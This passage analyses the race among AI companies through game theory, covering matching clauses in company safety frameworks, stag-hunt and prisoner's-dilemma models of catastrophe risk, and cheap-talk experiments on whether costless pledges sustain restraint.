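If companies could bind themselves, they would not need repeated play to sustain cooperation. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) imagines two players who each submit a computer program to play a single prisoner's dilemma for them. Each program can read the other's text. Suppose both players submit the same program, which cooperates if the two texts are identical and defects if they are not. Both programs then cooperate, and with the payoffs used here each player gets 3. If one player submits a different program instead, the other player's program defects, and the player who changed gets at most 1. Neither gains by changing alone, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium even though the game is played only once. Tennenholtz presents this as a way to give an exact meaning to "I will cooperate if you will cooperate".

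It works because the response to a defection comes at the same moment as the defection, as if w were 0. But it is brittle, because two programs that do the same thing but are worded slightly differently will defect against each other, and two companies' lawyers would be unlikely to draft identical clauses. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) removes this weakness with programs that search for a proof of what the other will do. These programs can cooperate without being copies, and they never cooperate with a program that defects.

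*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of a divorcing couple in a prisoner's dilemma. Each spouse can hire a tough lawyer, who is always aggressive, or a flexible lawyer, who cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive towards everyone else. With the payoffs used here, a spouse who hires a flexible lawyer gets 3 if the other spouse does too. Against any other choice, the spouse gets the same as from aggression, so hiring a flexible lawyer never does worse than aggression. The paper also proves that in two-player games with a rich enough set of such commitment devices, the players can reach in equilibrium any feasible outcome that gives each of them at least the payoff the other could hold them to. In the prisoner's dilemma, these outcomes include both joint restraint and joint racing, so even binding commitments do not guarantee restraint.

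Shops make a similar commitment when they advertise that they will match any competitor's price. As Kalai and colleagues point out, such clauses can make the monopoly price the best choice for every seller, whatever the others do. A shop that cut its price would win no customers, because its competitors' prices would fall too. Keeping prices high corresponds to restraint by AI companies, so the precedent is encouraging for them, although in retail it means that shoppers pay more. But an AI company's internal safeguards are mostly hidden, whereas a shop's prices are on display and its customers have every reason to tell it about a cheaper offer.

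No AI company has a device like these. People inside the company interpret its clause and can amend it, and no machine or court carries it out. A contract between rivals would come closer, since each side's duty to honour it depends on the other's, but Amodei has warned that some forms of coordination among AI companies are legally difficult. The work on binding commitments therefore shows what matching could do if companies could bind themselves, while the existing clauses depend on repeated play.

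### Where a matching clause starts

Kalai and colleagues also notice that if both players in a prisoner's dilemma commit to doing whatever the other does, they can keep their commitments equally well by both cooperating or both defecting. What each company does before it has learned anything about the other therefore matters a great deal.

A matching clause can make either restraint or racing the default. A company can promise to keep its safeguards unless it has evidence that its rival has dropped its own, or to hold back only once it has evidence that its rival is doing so. Suppose that neither company can tell what the other is doing. Under the same payoff table, two companies that made the first promise both hold back and get 3 each, while two that made the second both race and get 1 each.

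OpenAI's clause permits it to lower its safeguards only after it has confirmed that another developer's release has changed the risk. If every leading company had this clause and obeyed it, none could use it, because one of them would have to lower its safeguards first, without that justification. Anthropic's clause requires it to delay only if it has strong evidence about its rivals. When companies cannot see what their rivals are doing, OpenAI's permission would therefore preserve more restraint than Anthropic's duty, even though a duty sounds stricter.

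Anthropic's June offer to slow down, in *When AI builds itself*, also takes racing as its starting point, and the company says only that it expects it would slow down. Trazzi, the organiser of Stop the AI Race, does not consider such an expectation a commitment, and the campaign exists to get one. *You should come to the AI protest*, an appeal to people who work at the laboratories, likewise says that companies have signalled openness to a conditional pause without committing to one. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has said that he would support a pause in principle, and marchers in London in February asked the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic to say the same, according to PauseAI (2026).

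The campaign's demand comes in two forms. SFist (2026) quotes the organisers asking company heads whether they would pause if every other major AI company paused. If they all said yes, each could keep racing while it waited for the others to stop, without breaking its word. In exchange4media's *'Stop the AI Race'* (2026), a company would pause if every other major laboratory agreed to pause. Companies can agree before any of them stops, so under this version they could all pause on the same day. Trazzi's remark in the same article that the pause could be enforced once everyone had agreed suggests that this is the plan. Both versions need Chinese companies to take part, as SFist points out.

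Starting from restraint is also risky, because a rival that secretly dropped its safeguards would get 5 for as long as the secret lasted, while the company that trusted it got 0. Anthropic calls the incentive to defect quietly "enormous", because whoever continues while others pause could take the lead. With the payoffs used here, a company that mistakenly keeps its safeguards against a secret racer gets 0 instead of 1, while two companies that mistakenly race because each doubts the other get 1 each instead of 3. Missing the chance of joint restraint is therefore the larger loss, but a company that feared losing the lead for good would put S, the payoff for restraint against a racer, far below 0 and might well choose to race.

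Matching also works less well if companies start from different positions, as OpenAI and Anthropic appear to do. If two companies simply copy each other's last move, and one starts with restraint while the other starts by racing, they will swap positions every round. Each then averages 2.5, less than the 3 it would get from steady restraint. Real companies would notice this and talk, but a clause that works well between two companies that share it may still work badly between companies with different clauses.

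*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) describes a program that cooperates outright with a small probability and otherwise does whatever its opponent would do against it. Oesterheld likens this to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that begins by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. The built-in chance of unconditional cooperation gives two such programs a starting point to copy, so they end up cooperating. A company could similarly adopt a safeguard first and make only its continuation depend on what rivals do.

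If the companies are already racing, one has to go first or all must move together. In Skyrms's fable about going first, one hunter, the Huntsman, hunts in turn with everyone else in a group. The others do whatever would have been best against their partners' last choices, but the Huntsman changes his mind much less often. If everyone is hunting hare and he switches to stag, the whole group will probably be hunting stag within two rounds. If he switches back, they follow, and over the long run they spend about half their time on each. He succeeds because he is slow to match the others, whereas a company that went back to racing as soon as its rivals failed to join it would give them no time to follow.

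Moving together avoids that risk. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes a pledge for employees, who would stop work on advancing AI models for a set number of months if enough of their colleagues at every frontier laboratory also signed. Companies could sign the same kind of pledge. A company that signed alone would carry on as before and get 1, the same as if it had not signed. If both signed, each would get 3. Signing therefore could not leave a company worse off as long as both kept to the pledge. But once the pause had begun, either could still get 5 by secretly resuming work. Each company would therefore have to detect and respond to a breach as quickly as under any other clause.

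## The case that the race is a stag hunt without any clause

A matching clause can remove a temptation only if a company would gain by racing while its rival held back, and some researchers doubt that it would. If a rushed model could cause a disaster that ruined its maker along with everyone else, a company might not want to race alone even if nobody would ever respond. The risk of disaster would then give companies a reason to hold back, and they would be in a stag hunt even without a clause.

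Suppose the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 in the first section's prisoner's dilemma left out a disaster that becomes possible as soon as anyone races, and that each company's expected loss from it is 3. Subtracting 3 from both companies' payoffs wherever at least one races gives this table.

| With a shared disaster | Rival restrains itself | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Company restrains itself** | 3, 3 | −3, 2 |
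| **Company races** | 2, −3 | −2, −2 |

If its rival holds back, a company now gets 3 by holding back too and 2 by racing. This makes the game a stag hunt, as would any expected loss above 2. But if the rival races, the company gets −2 by racing and −3 by holding back. Racing is still better by 1, as before, because the rival has already made the disaster possible and the company bears the expected loss whatever it does. Much of the disagreement among people who model the race comes from the payoffs in this second column, where the rival races.

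### Three kinds of race

Katja Grace's *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) compares three games in which each player starts with ten units of wealth. In the "arms race", building weapons costs one unit, and a player who builds alone takes all of the other's wealth. Building is better whatever the other player does. In the "suicide race", everyone loses everything if anyone builds, so there is no reason to build.

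In Grace's third game, the "safety-or-suicide race", there is a 50 per cent chance that everything is destroyed if anyone builds, and otherwise the players are back in the arms race. If neither builds, neither gains or loses anything. If one builds alone, it expects to lose 1, because its equal chances of winning 10 and losing 10 cancel out and building costs 1. The other player loses 10 whether or not everything is destroyed. If both build, each expects to lose 6. Each player therefore does best by copying the other, as in any stag hunt.

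With Grace's other numbers unchanged, the game is a stag hunt whenever the chance of destruction is between 45 and 90 per cent. Below 45 per cent, a player expects to gain by building alone, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Above 90 per cent, it is better not to build even if the other player does. Grace acknowledges that these numbers are made up, so they can't show that AI companies are in a stag hunt. Grace uses them only to argue that it is far from obvious that the companies are in an arms race.

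AI companies are racing, and say so, but that doesn't show that racing is in their interest. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) uses the example of several cities, each hurrying to haul a wooden horse through its gates before its enemies can get one. None of them knows whether its horse holds treasure or soldiers, so hurrying may not be in their interest. The racing also doesn't show which game the companies are in, since joint racing is an equilibrium of both the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt.

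### How likely the disaster has to be

In August 2026 a philosophy teacher worked out where one game turns into the other, in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. Two players each decide whether to build a superintelligent AI. If neither builds, nothing changes and both get 0. If one builds alone, it keeps control of its AI with probability 1 − p and gets W, the value of winning. With probability p it loses control and everyone suffers the disaster, whose value D is negative. The lone builder therefore expects

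(1 − p)W + pD.

Racing alone is worse than joint restraint if this is less than 0, that is, if p|D| is greater than (1 − p)W, where |D| is the size of the loss. Collecting the terms in p gives the crossover point:

p = W / (W + |D|).

If the disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the crossover is a 10 per cent chance of disaster, and a company that sees a higher chance would not want to race alone. If the disaster is 99 times as bad, the crossover is 1 per cent.

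The essay also assumes that losing to a rival's well-behaved AI is as bad as winning is good, and that if both players build, each has an even chance of being first. The expected gains and losses then cancel, so each player expects pD. A player that holds back while the other builds expects less, pD − (1 − p)W. Building is therefore the best reply to building on both sides of the crossover, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma below it and a stag hunt above it.

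The essay is partly a rebuttal of Hunter Ash, who had argued that deterrence cannot work for AI unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%", because a country that holds back while its rival secretly succeeds has lost. The formula gives 50 per cent only if the disaster is no worse than winning is good. It also leaves out how bad losing would be, since a company cannot lose to a rival that isn't racing. Ash's worry does affect how confident a company must be that its rival will hold back too, because the worse it is to lose, the more the company risks by holding back.

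The essay notes that Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 per cent or more, and that other company heads have said it is not zero. If Amodei and Musk also think a disaster would be at least nine times as bad as winning would be good, they are at the crossover or past it. But p is the chance that a company's own AI goes wrong, and every company may think itself more careful than the rest. A company that put its own risk at 5 per cent, with a disaster still nine times as bad, would expect to gain half of W by racing alone. In a 2023 article for TIME, Grace compared AI to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. One person reasons that the ice may break if he sprints, but that he can surely sprint more carefully than Bob, who might go for it anyway.

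W and D also have to be measured by their value to whoever makes the decision. Grace points out that whether Meta beats Microsoft may hardly matter to most people but matters a great deal to researchers and investors who want fame and fortune. One reader of the LessWrong essay added that an executive might expect superintelligence to save him from dying of old age. A long joint pause would then be worth less than 0 to him, and the crossover would be higher.

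Executives' support for a joint pause is weaker evidence of a stag hunt than it appears, because players in a prisoner's dilemma would also rather all hold back than all race. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that in January Demis Hassabis, when asked, favoured a pause if every competitor paused too, and that Amodei agreed. Fudenberg and Koh take this to suggest that each firm wants to slow down if its rivals do. But the companies are in a stag hunt only if each would still hold back when it could race alone and get away with it, and nobody asked the two executives whether they would.

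### Models in which companies race anyway

Some economic models seem to give the opposite answer. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, RAND, 2025) assumes that one of two countries is certain to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. Each country chooses either a normal pace or an accelerated one that gives less attention to risk. The first to reach AGI gets a payoff of A, and the second gets B. If either country accelerates, both also lose c, the expected harm from a catastrophe.

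Two countries that choose the same pace have an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, its chance rises to 1 − x and the slower country's falls to x. Accelerating alone therefore gains a country (0.5 − x)(A − B), but adds c in expected harm from catastrophe. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if the gain is greater than c, and in what the report calls a coordination game, here a stag hunt, if it is less. For instance, if A is 10, B is 2 and x is a quarter, the gain is 2, so the race is a stag hunt when c is above 2.

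Despite the report's title, its model gives nearly the same result as the LessWrong one when both have the same inputs. If a lone racer is sure to win, losing is as bad as winning is good, and the disaster is nine times as bad, the crossover is at a risk of about 11 per cent in RAND's model and 10 per cent in the LessWrong model. They differ because RAND subtracts the disaster from the prize, while in the LessWrong model the disaster replaces it. If a lone racer has only a three-in-four chance of winning, RAND's crossover drops below 6 per cent. A country that keeps to the normal pace alongside its rival still has an even chance of being first, so it has less to gain by accelerating. This is also closer to the situation under a matching clause, where companies that keep their safeguards go on building AI.

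Abraham and colleagues stress acceleration because they think both countries see the benefits of being first as greater than the risks. As long as that holds, they expect each country to accelerate, until there are ways to coordinate based on a common understanding of the danger. This is a judgement about the size of c, and the game has the same structure as in the LessWrong essay.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, disagrees more fundamentally. In Tan's model, two players are already racing to deploy AGI, and the one that comes second gets almost nothing. A catastrophe would hit both players, whoever caused it, so the expected loss is the same whether a player deploys or waits, and it cancels out of the comparison. The same happens in the second column of the table above, where racing would still be better by 1 if the expected loss were 300 instead of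 3.

Tan calls the result a "suicide region", a range of conditions in which rational players deploy even though deploying has a negative expected value once they count the disaster. A worse disaster makes this region larger because it gives more deployments a negative expected value without deterring the players. Tan's remedies change the private payoffs by making the company that deploys liable for the damage or by giving the loser a share of the prize.

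Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar result for a market with many firms. In their model, each firm divides its resources between speed and safety, and the more firms there are, the more each devotes to speed. Above a critical number of firms, they all keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she teaches, that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

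These models differ from Grace's and the LessWrong essay's in what a company expects to happen if it holds back. If its rivals would hold back too, its restraint helps to prevent the disaster, so the harm the disaster would do is a reason not to race. If they would race regardless, the disaster is just as likely either way and gives the company no reason to hold back. Tan makes the same distinction when comparing the paper's model with RAND's. In RAND's model the players choose before the race begins, while Tan's assumes that the race is under way and that the rival will accelerate by default. But even in a stag hunt, a player who assumes the other will race should race too. Tan's argument therefore explains why companies might stay in a race once they are in one, but it doesn't rule out a better equilibrium.

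In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, if one firm credibly commits to going more slowly and spending more on safety, its competitors should slow down too, and every firm can end up better off. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, such a commitment would not change what competitors do.

The cancellation also depends on one racer being as dangerous as two. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that their results could change if a second racer added to the risk. A company would then have some reason to hold back even if the race went ahead without it. Grace found a related case using a spreadsheet model in which one player's safety work also makes the other's AI safer, by half as much. The rival puts everything into speed, and unsafe AI has a 7 per cent chance of causing doom and another 7 per cent chance of locking the world into something mediocre. The best choice is still to put everything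 into safety and let the rival win, because making the likely winner safer is worth more than a chance of beating it. This result depends on the rival using the safety work, which a friend of Grace's doubted would happen.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects to another part of the prisoner's dilemma model, arguing that racing makes opponents more likely to race. If so, a company can't treat its rival's choice as fixed when making its own.

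*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) derives all of these outcomes from a single model of two states, in which racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. If the states think a catastrophe would be bad enough, both pause whatever the other does. If they think it would be much less bad, both race, especially when they are nearly level. In between is a region where each would pause if it trusted the other to, and there is also a region where only the leader pauses. Roussel and colleagues concede that the scope for a pause currently looks limited, but argue that it is growing, citing open letters and opinion polls as signs that people increasingly fear losing control of AI. Those are at best indirect evidence about the beliefs of the few people who would have to decide.

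### A race that companies can slow at any time

In all the models so far, except Tan's and a repeated version of RAND's, companies choose only once. Real companies can speed up, slow down and watch one another. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) was published in September, about three weeks after Amodei's call to pace the frontier. It models two firms that choose their speed of development at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A firm's capability is the sum of its past progress, and the frontier is the leading firm's capability.

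A safety threshold, which could represent the state of safety research or society's readiness, advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Once the frontier passes it, a disaster can strike at any time. The hazard, or the rate at which disasters tend to strike, stays the same or rises as the frontier pulls further ahead. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. The firms care only about profits, so the model doesn't assume that executives have a conscience, though Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier to sustain if they did.

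Until then, each firm's profits grow with its own capability at the rate α and shrink with its rival's at the rate β. Since α is larger than β, both firms' profits rise when they advance together. Restraint means keeping level with the safety threshold, which the paper calls pacing. Because the hazard can change during a race, the paper summarizes it as the effective hazard. This is the constant hazard that would give a joint race from the threshold the same value as it has under the actual, changing hazard.

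The paper's main theorem compares the effective hazard with two cutoffs. The middle column of the table gives their values for α = 2, β = 1 and g = 1/2.

| Effective hazard | In the example | What is an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing; the firms cannot sustain permanent joint pacing |
| Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α | 0.5 to 1 | Both racing and pacing |
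| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 | Pacing; racing regardless of the state of play is not an equilibrium |

The lower cutoff comes from comparing both firms racing with both pacing. If both race, each advances faster by 1 − g, and a joint advance raises profits at the rate α − β, so their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). If the hazard is below this cutoff, both firms expect to make more money by racing together than by pacing together. The game is then neither a prisoner's dilemma nor a stag hunt, because the firms do not prefer mutual pacing to mutual racing. The public, which would suffer from a disaster without sharing in the profits, might well prefer that they pace, but a matching clause would not help.

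The upper cutoff concerns a firm whose rival will race whatever happens. By slowing to the threshold's pace, the firm gives up growth of (1 − g)α. Slowing doesn't reduce the harm from the rival's progress, since the rival advances either way. If the hazard is greater than (1 − g)α, a firm that is ahead gains by slowing down for a while even on its own, because it sets the frontier and can make both firms safe until the other catches up. The two cutoffs differ by (1 − g)β, so the firms face two equilibria only because each one's progress hurts the other.

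Faster progress on safety lowers both cutoffs. With g at 0.9 instead of 0.5, and a hazard constant above the threshold, the cutoffs would be 0.1 and 0.2. Firms then have less to gain by racing, because they can grow almost as fast without danger. A higher hazard also favours pacing, and greater patience can too, because a patient firm gives more weight to dangers later in a race.

Fudenberg and Koh give an example from the middle region, with an effective hazard of 0.9. One firm starts level with the safety threshold and slightly ahead of its rival. Racing from the beginning gives it a total payoff of 0.3448 per unit of its initial profit. If it instead slows to the threshold's pace until the rival catches up, and the rival then slows down too, it gets about 0.370. But if the rival keeps racing, the leader has to race again and gets only 0.3396. A leader that expects this will race from the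 beginning, even though there is a better equilibrium that it cannot reach alone.

This result depends only partly on the shared disaster. It also depends on the firms in the model seeing each other's progress immediately and being able to respond at once. Suppose instead that two firms start level at the threshold and each must commit permanently to racing or pacing. With a constant hazard of 0.9 above the threshold, racing alone would be worth 0.417, joint pacing 0.400, joint racing 0.345 and pacing alone 0.256, which would make the game a prisoner's dilemma. With these fixed speeds, it would become a stag hunt only if the hazard exceeded the upper cutoff of 1.

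Between the two cutoffs, the firms hold back because each would respond if the other raced, and Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing is harder to sustain when firms learn of each other's progress late. This restraint follows from the matching argument, with an unanswered share of zero, and the firms don't have to announce anything for it to work. The claim that firms need no clause is therefore better supported than the claim that they need no matching. The second claim holds only above the upper cutoff, where the prospect of disaster is enough to deter a firm from racing alone.

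The paper's third proposition makes the connection exact, for a wider range of profit functions and for firms whose plans can depend on everything that has happened so far. Provided the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α, two firms that start level at the safety threshold can sustain joint pacing for ever if and only if each prefers it to joint racing at every capability level they will pass through. They sustain it by threatening to race for ever if either departs from the agreed pace.

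The proof rests on two observations. A firm that stops pacing will end up in a joint race, so it gains nothing by stopping if pacing is worth at least as much. And a firm can always secure the value of a joint race by racing, so no threat could make it accept less. In the notation of the earlier sections, the condition is that R is at least P. The limit on the hazard keeps the threat of racing credible, because if the danger were greater, a firm might prefer slowing down to carrying out the threat. Both firms have to meet the condition. If one of them would do better in a joint race at some later stage, permanent pacing fails for both.

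### What is left for a clause to do

If this view is right, a clause adds little as a threat, since a rival can work out without reading OpenAI's framework that OpenAI would respond to racing by racing. Each company lacks assurance that the other will hold back. The LessWrong essay draws the same conclusion about treaties, which in a stag hunt would not strictly need enforcement once each side was sure the other would comply. That assurance is hard to achieve and depends on verification.

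Companies that can see each other perfectly might not need a clause even for this. Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* models firms that cannot start again once they stop. It shows that two firms known to be rational will both stop by a certain point, because each knows that the other will see it stop and will then want to stop too. But AI companies do much of their work out of sight, so a clause could still be useful if it told a rival what to expect and committed the company to showing that it was keeping its word.

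How sure a company must be that its rival will hold back varies considerably between models. The minimum probability is 50 per cent in the table at the start of this section and 80 per cent in Grace's safety-or-suicide race. In the LessWrong model, a company exactly at the crossover would have to be certain, because joint restraint gives it nothing it couldn't get by racing alone. If a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the minimum falls to 44 per cent once the chance of disaster reaches 20 per cent. So even when a race is a stag hunt, it may be so close to the crossover that almost no realistic promise would persuade a company to hold back.

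The leader in Fudenberg and Koh's example needs much less. Slowing down lowers its payoff by only 0.0052 if the rival races on and raises it by about 0.025 if the rival slows too, so it should slow down if it sees more than a 17 per cent chance that the rival will follow. The figure is low because the leader can start racing again as soon as it sees that the rival has not slowed down. If it could not see this, it would need to be more confident that the rival would slow down.

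## The case that a costless pledge changes nothing

Companies that stay in a race only because each doubts the other could try to reassure each other by saying what they will do. A matching clause is one such statement, but it binds no one. Economists call statements like this cheap talk, and a pledge is costless in this sense if a company loses nothing by making or breaking it. One line of argument in game theory holds that a rival should ignore a costless pledge, even when both companies would gain if the rival believed it.

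### Why every company would make the same promise

In the matching game with a three-month response (w = 0.25), a company that has already decided to drop its safeguards gets 2 against a matcher and only 1 against another dropper. It therefore wants its rival to be a matcher, which gives it a reason to promise that it will match too. A company that does intend to match also wants its rival to match, and makes the same promise. The rival can't tell from the promise which kind of company made it.

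The game theorist Robert Aumann made this argument about stag hunts in 1990. Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, sets out Aumann's example. Two players get 9 each if both take a risky action and 7 each if both play safe. If only one plays safe, that player gets 8 and the other gets 0. A player who intends to play safe gets 8 instead of 7 by persuading the other to take the risk, so an agreement to take it together tells neither player what the other will do. The argument persuaded John Harsanyi to stop giving priority to payoff dominance, and by 1995 he wanted to use only risk dominance to choose between equilibria.

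This doesn't mean that the companies will race. In Aumann's example, a player should take the risk only if at least seven-eighths sure that the other will too, whereas in the matching game a one-in-five chance is enough. If a company had no idea what its rival would do and so treated the odds as even, it would expect 1.875 from matching (the average of 3 and 0.75) and 1.5 from dropping, so it would match without any communication. The argument is more serious where companies need a lot of reassurance. In the first section's stag hunt, a company has to be two-thirds sure that its rival will show restraint, and a company that intends to race still gets 3 instead of 2 if it can talk the rival into restraint.

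A company's incentive to mislead its rival also depends on how fast the rival responds. A company that drops its safeguards gains 4w by winning its rival's trust, or 1 when w = 0.25. The gain is zero when w = 0, so a company that expects an immediate response has no reason to lie about its plans.

### Two tests for a pledge

Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, distinguish two properties of a promise. It is self-committing if the speaker would want to keep it once the listener believed it. It is self-signaling if the speaker would want the listener to believe it only if it were true. When two friends want to eat together and one says which restaurant she is going to, her statement has both properties. Once she expects her friend to be there, she wants to go there herself, and she has no wish to send him to the wrong place.

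In a prisoner's dilemma, a promise of restraint is neither self-committing nor self-signaling. The speaker would break it even if the listener believed it, and would want the listener to believe it whether or not the speaker planned to keep it. In a stag hunt, the promise is self-committing but still not self-signaling. A company at w = 0.25 that expects its rival to believe its clause gets 3 by honouring the clause and 2 by breaking it, so it should honour it. But it would want the rival to believe the clause even if it planned to break it.

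Farrell and Rabin think Aumann's argument has merit but suspect that talk would still help the players considerably in reaching the better equilibrium. They concede that listeners can always treat every message as noise, in which case speakers have no reason to say anything meaningful. But they think people who share a language rarely do this, and instead start from the ordinary meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it.

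One of Farrell and Rabin's examples closely resembles a matching clause. Two firms have been competing on output, and one tells the other: "You cut your output, and I'll cut mine." Farrell and Rabin read this as a proposal that both hold back until one of them cheats, after which they compete as before. The proposal is self-committing if the firms care enough about the future. It is not self-signaling, because even a firm that plans to cheat gains when the other holds back. They add that it would become self-signaling if the punishment left the cheater sufficiently worse off than if nobody had ever held back. At w = 0.25, a race that followed a breach would have to be worth less than about −0.33 to the company that caused it, compared with 1 for an ordinary race. Existing clauses include no such punishment. They permit a company to relax its safety measures after its rival does, which only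 restores the ordinary race.

Joseph Farrell had also suggested, in 1988, that the order of events matters. Aumann's argument is compelling if a player chooses an action before deciding what to say, but its force is much less clear if the player speaks first, because the promise itself may change what the player wants to do.

### What people do in experiments

In *Communication in coordination games* (1992), Russell Cooper and three co-authors had people play a stag hunt in which playing safe earned 800 points whatever the other player did. The risky action earned 1,000 if both players took it and nothing otherwise. According to Charness, over the last 11 of 22 rounds, both players took the risk in none of the games without messages, 53 per cent of those in which one player could announce a plan, and 90 per cent of those in which both could. But a player who meant to play safe gained nothing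 by misleading the other, so the experiment did not test Aumann's argument. The game resembles matching with an instant response.

Clark, Kay and Sefton changed that feature of the game in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (1997; journal version 2001). They recruited 160 people at the University of Manchester, and each played ten rounds against different opponents. Some played with the payoffs Cooper and his co-authors had used. For the rest, playing safe paid 900 if the other player took the risk and 700 if not, so a player could now profit by misleading the other. In the sessions with messages, both players typed their intentions before choosing.

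People promised to take the risk about equally often in both games, but they kept the promise 87 per cent of the time in the first, where misleading the other player brought no gain, and 45 per cent of the time in the second, where it did. Even when both players had promised, they took the risk less than half the time in the second game, against more than 96 per cent in the first. Messages in the second game also raised the rate of mismatches, in which only one player took the risk, from 27 per cent to 47 per cent. For AI companies, a mismatch means that one holds back while the other races, so talk that some people trust and others exploit can be worse than silence for those who trust it.

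Charness got nearly the opposite result with 252 participants in Barcelona. One player in each pair wrote down an intention, and then both chose. The writer could profit by misleading the other player, as in Aumann's example, yet 95 per cent of the messages promised the risky action, and both players took it after 90 per cent of those promises. The results were similar whether a player had to be two-thirds or seven-eighths sure that the other would take the risky action for it to be worth taking. In a prisoner's dilemma, 79 per cent of the messages promised cooperation but only about one in ten of the people who promised it cooperated, so the students were not simply honest.

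Charness then tested Farrell's point by making senders choose before they wrote their messages. Of these senders, 82 per cent still claimed to have taken the risk, but only 57 per cent of those who said so had taken it. Both players took the risk in 38 per cent of games. Results varied widely between groups of six. In one group everyone who sent or received that claim took the risk, and in another almost nobody did. On the most cautious statistical test, these results did not differ significantly from those of people who had sent no messages.

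Agranov (2024), in *Communication in stag hunt games*, repeated the comparison online with 136 people and added a version in which only one player gained from moving to the better equilibrium. Messages helped far less in that version, mainly because people proposed the risky action less often. The table gives the share of games in which both players chose the risky action.

| Experiment | No messages | One player speaks | Both speak |
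|---|---|---|---|
| Cooper and colleagues, misleading brings no gain | 0% | 53% | 90% |
| Clark and colleagues, misleading brings no gain | 2% | – | 70% |
| Clark and colleagues, misleading pays | 5.5% | – | 18.5% |
| Charness, misleading pays | 16% | 86% | – |
| Charness, sender chooses before writing | – | 38% | – |
| Agranov, both players gain | 20% | 90% | 51% |
| Agranov, only one player gains | 2% | 27% | 28% |

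In experiments, talk helped to some degree in nearly every version of the stag hunt, so the claim that it changes nothing is too strong as a description of how people behave. *Communication increases cooperation among students* (2025) reports a more recent experiment in which players had to discover information together. They got better at coordinating on the stag only when they could communicate.

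It is harder to say how much talk helps. When Charness used the payoffs from the second Manchester game but let only one player send a message, in writing, both players took the risk 84 per cent of the time. The payoffs alone therefore can't explain the difference between the two studies. It may come from the number of players who could send messages, from whether the messages were handwritten or typed, or from differences between the students. Charness did not claim to know which.

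AI companies are more like the players in the less encouraging versions of these experiments. Several of them speak at once, and they would benefit from misleading a rival. A rival also can't tell whether a company published its clause before or after settling its plans. A company that has already planned its next few models when it publishes a promise is like Charness's senders who had already chosen. But companies deal with the same few rivals for years under their own names, while the players in these experiments were anonymous and had a new partner each round.

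### When a rival might race whatever happens

Each player in these experiments knew what the other stood to gain, but companies don't know this about their rivals, and even a small doubt can matter a lot. Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, model two countries that each decide whether to build new weapons. If neither builds, both get 0. The cost of building, c, differs between countries, and each knows only its own. A country that builds alone pays c but gains an advantage worth μ, and its unarmed rival loses d. Because d is larger than any possible c, a country whose rival builds always does better to build too.

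If a country's cost of building is below μ, it builds whatever the other does, as in a prisoner's dilemma. Every other country is in a stag hunt and would rather that neither built. Suppose that costs are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, that d is 2 and that μ is 0.01. The chance that a given rival is sure to build is then 1 per cent. But a country facing that chance of losing 2 will also build if its own cost is below about 0.03. That raises the chance that a rival builds to 3 per cent, so countries with costs up to about 0.07 build too. Repeating this reasoning raises the chance to 15, 31 and 62 per cent, and then to certainty. Both countries build, although there is a 98 per cent chance that neither wanted to unless the other did.

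Baliga and Sjöström show exactly when this happens. Let F(c) be the probability that a country's cost is c or less. If F(c) × d is at least c for every possible cost, an arms race is the only equilibrium for any μ above zero. The condition means that, at each level of cost, enough countries have lower costs to frighten a country at that level into building. It holds in the example, where F(c) × d is 2c. The condition fails if keen builders are rare enough, or if each side has a good idea of the other's costs, because the fear then stops spreading before it reaches everyone.

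Now let the two countries send each other messages before they choose. The obvious scheme, in which keen countries admit that they are hawks and the rest say that they are doves, doesn't work. A hawk's admission would make the other side arm, so hawks would call themselves doves. Baliga and Sjöström found a stranger equilibrium that does work:

- The keenest countries say "dove" and then build, hoping to catch the other side unarmed.
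- Countries that are fairly keen say "hawk". They hold back if the other side also says "hawk", and build if it says "dove".
- The remaining countries, which are the great majority when μ is small, say "dove". They hold back if they hear "dove" in return and build if they hear "hawk".

A fairly keen country admits to being a hawk because it cares most about matching its rival, and after a "hawk" message it always knows what the rival will do. This also means that two countries that have both said "dove" know that neither is fairly keen. Without that middle group, fear can't spread from the keenest countries to the rest. In the example, about 7 per cent of countries are deceitful doves, 11 per cent are hawks and 81 per cent are honest doves. Both sides hold back about 68 per cent of the time, whereas without messages they never would.

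Baliga and Sjöström prove that the chance of an arms race approaches zero as countries that would build regardless become rarer. In the example, if only one country in a thousand would build regardless (μ = 0.001), there is an equilibrium in which both sides hold back about 88 per cent of the time. This equilibrium no longer exists if μ rises above roughly 0.04, and even when it does exist, there is always another in which neither side listens to the other. *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma* (Acharya and Ramsay, 2013), however, finds that in many situations letting the countries talk does not enable them to cooperate.

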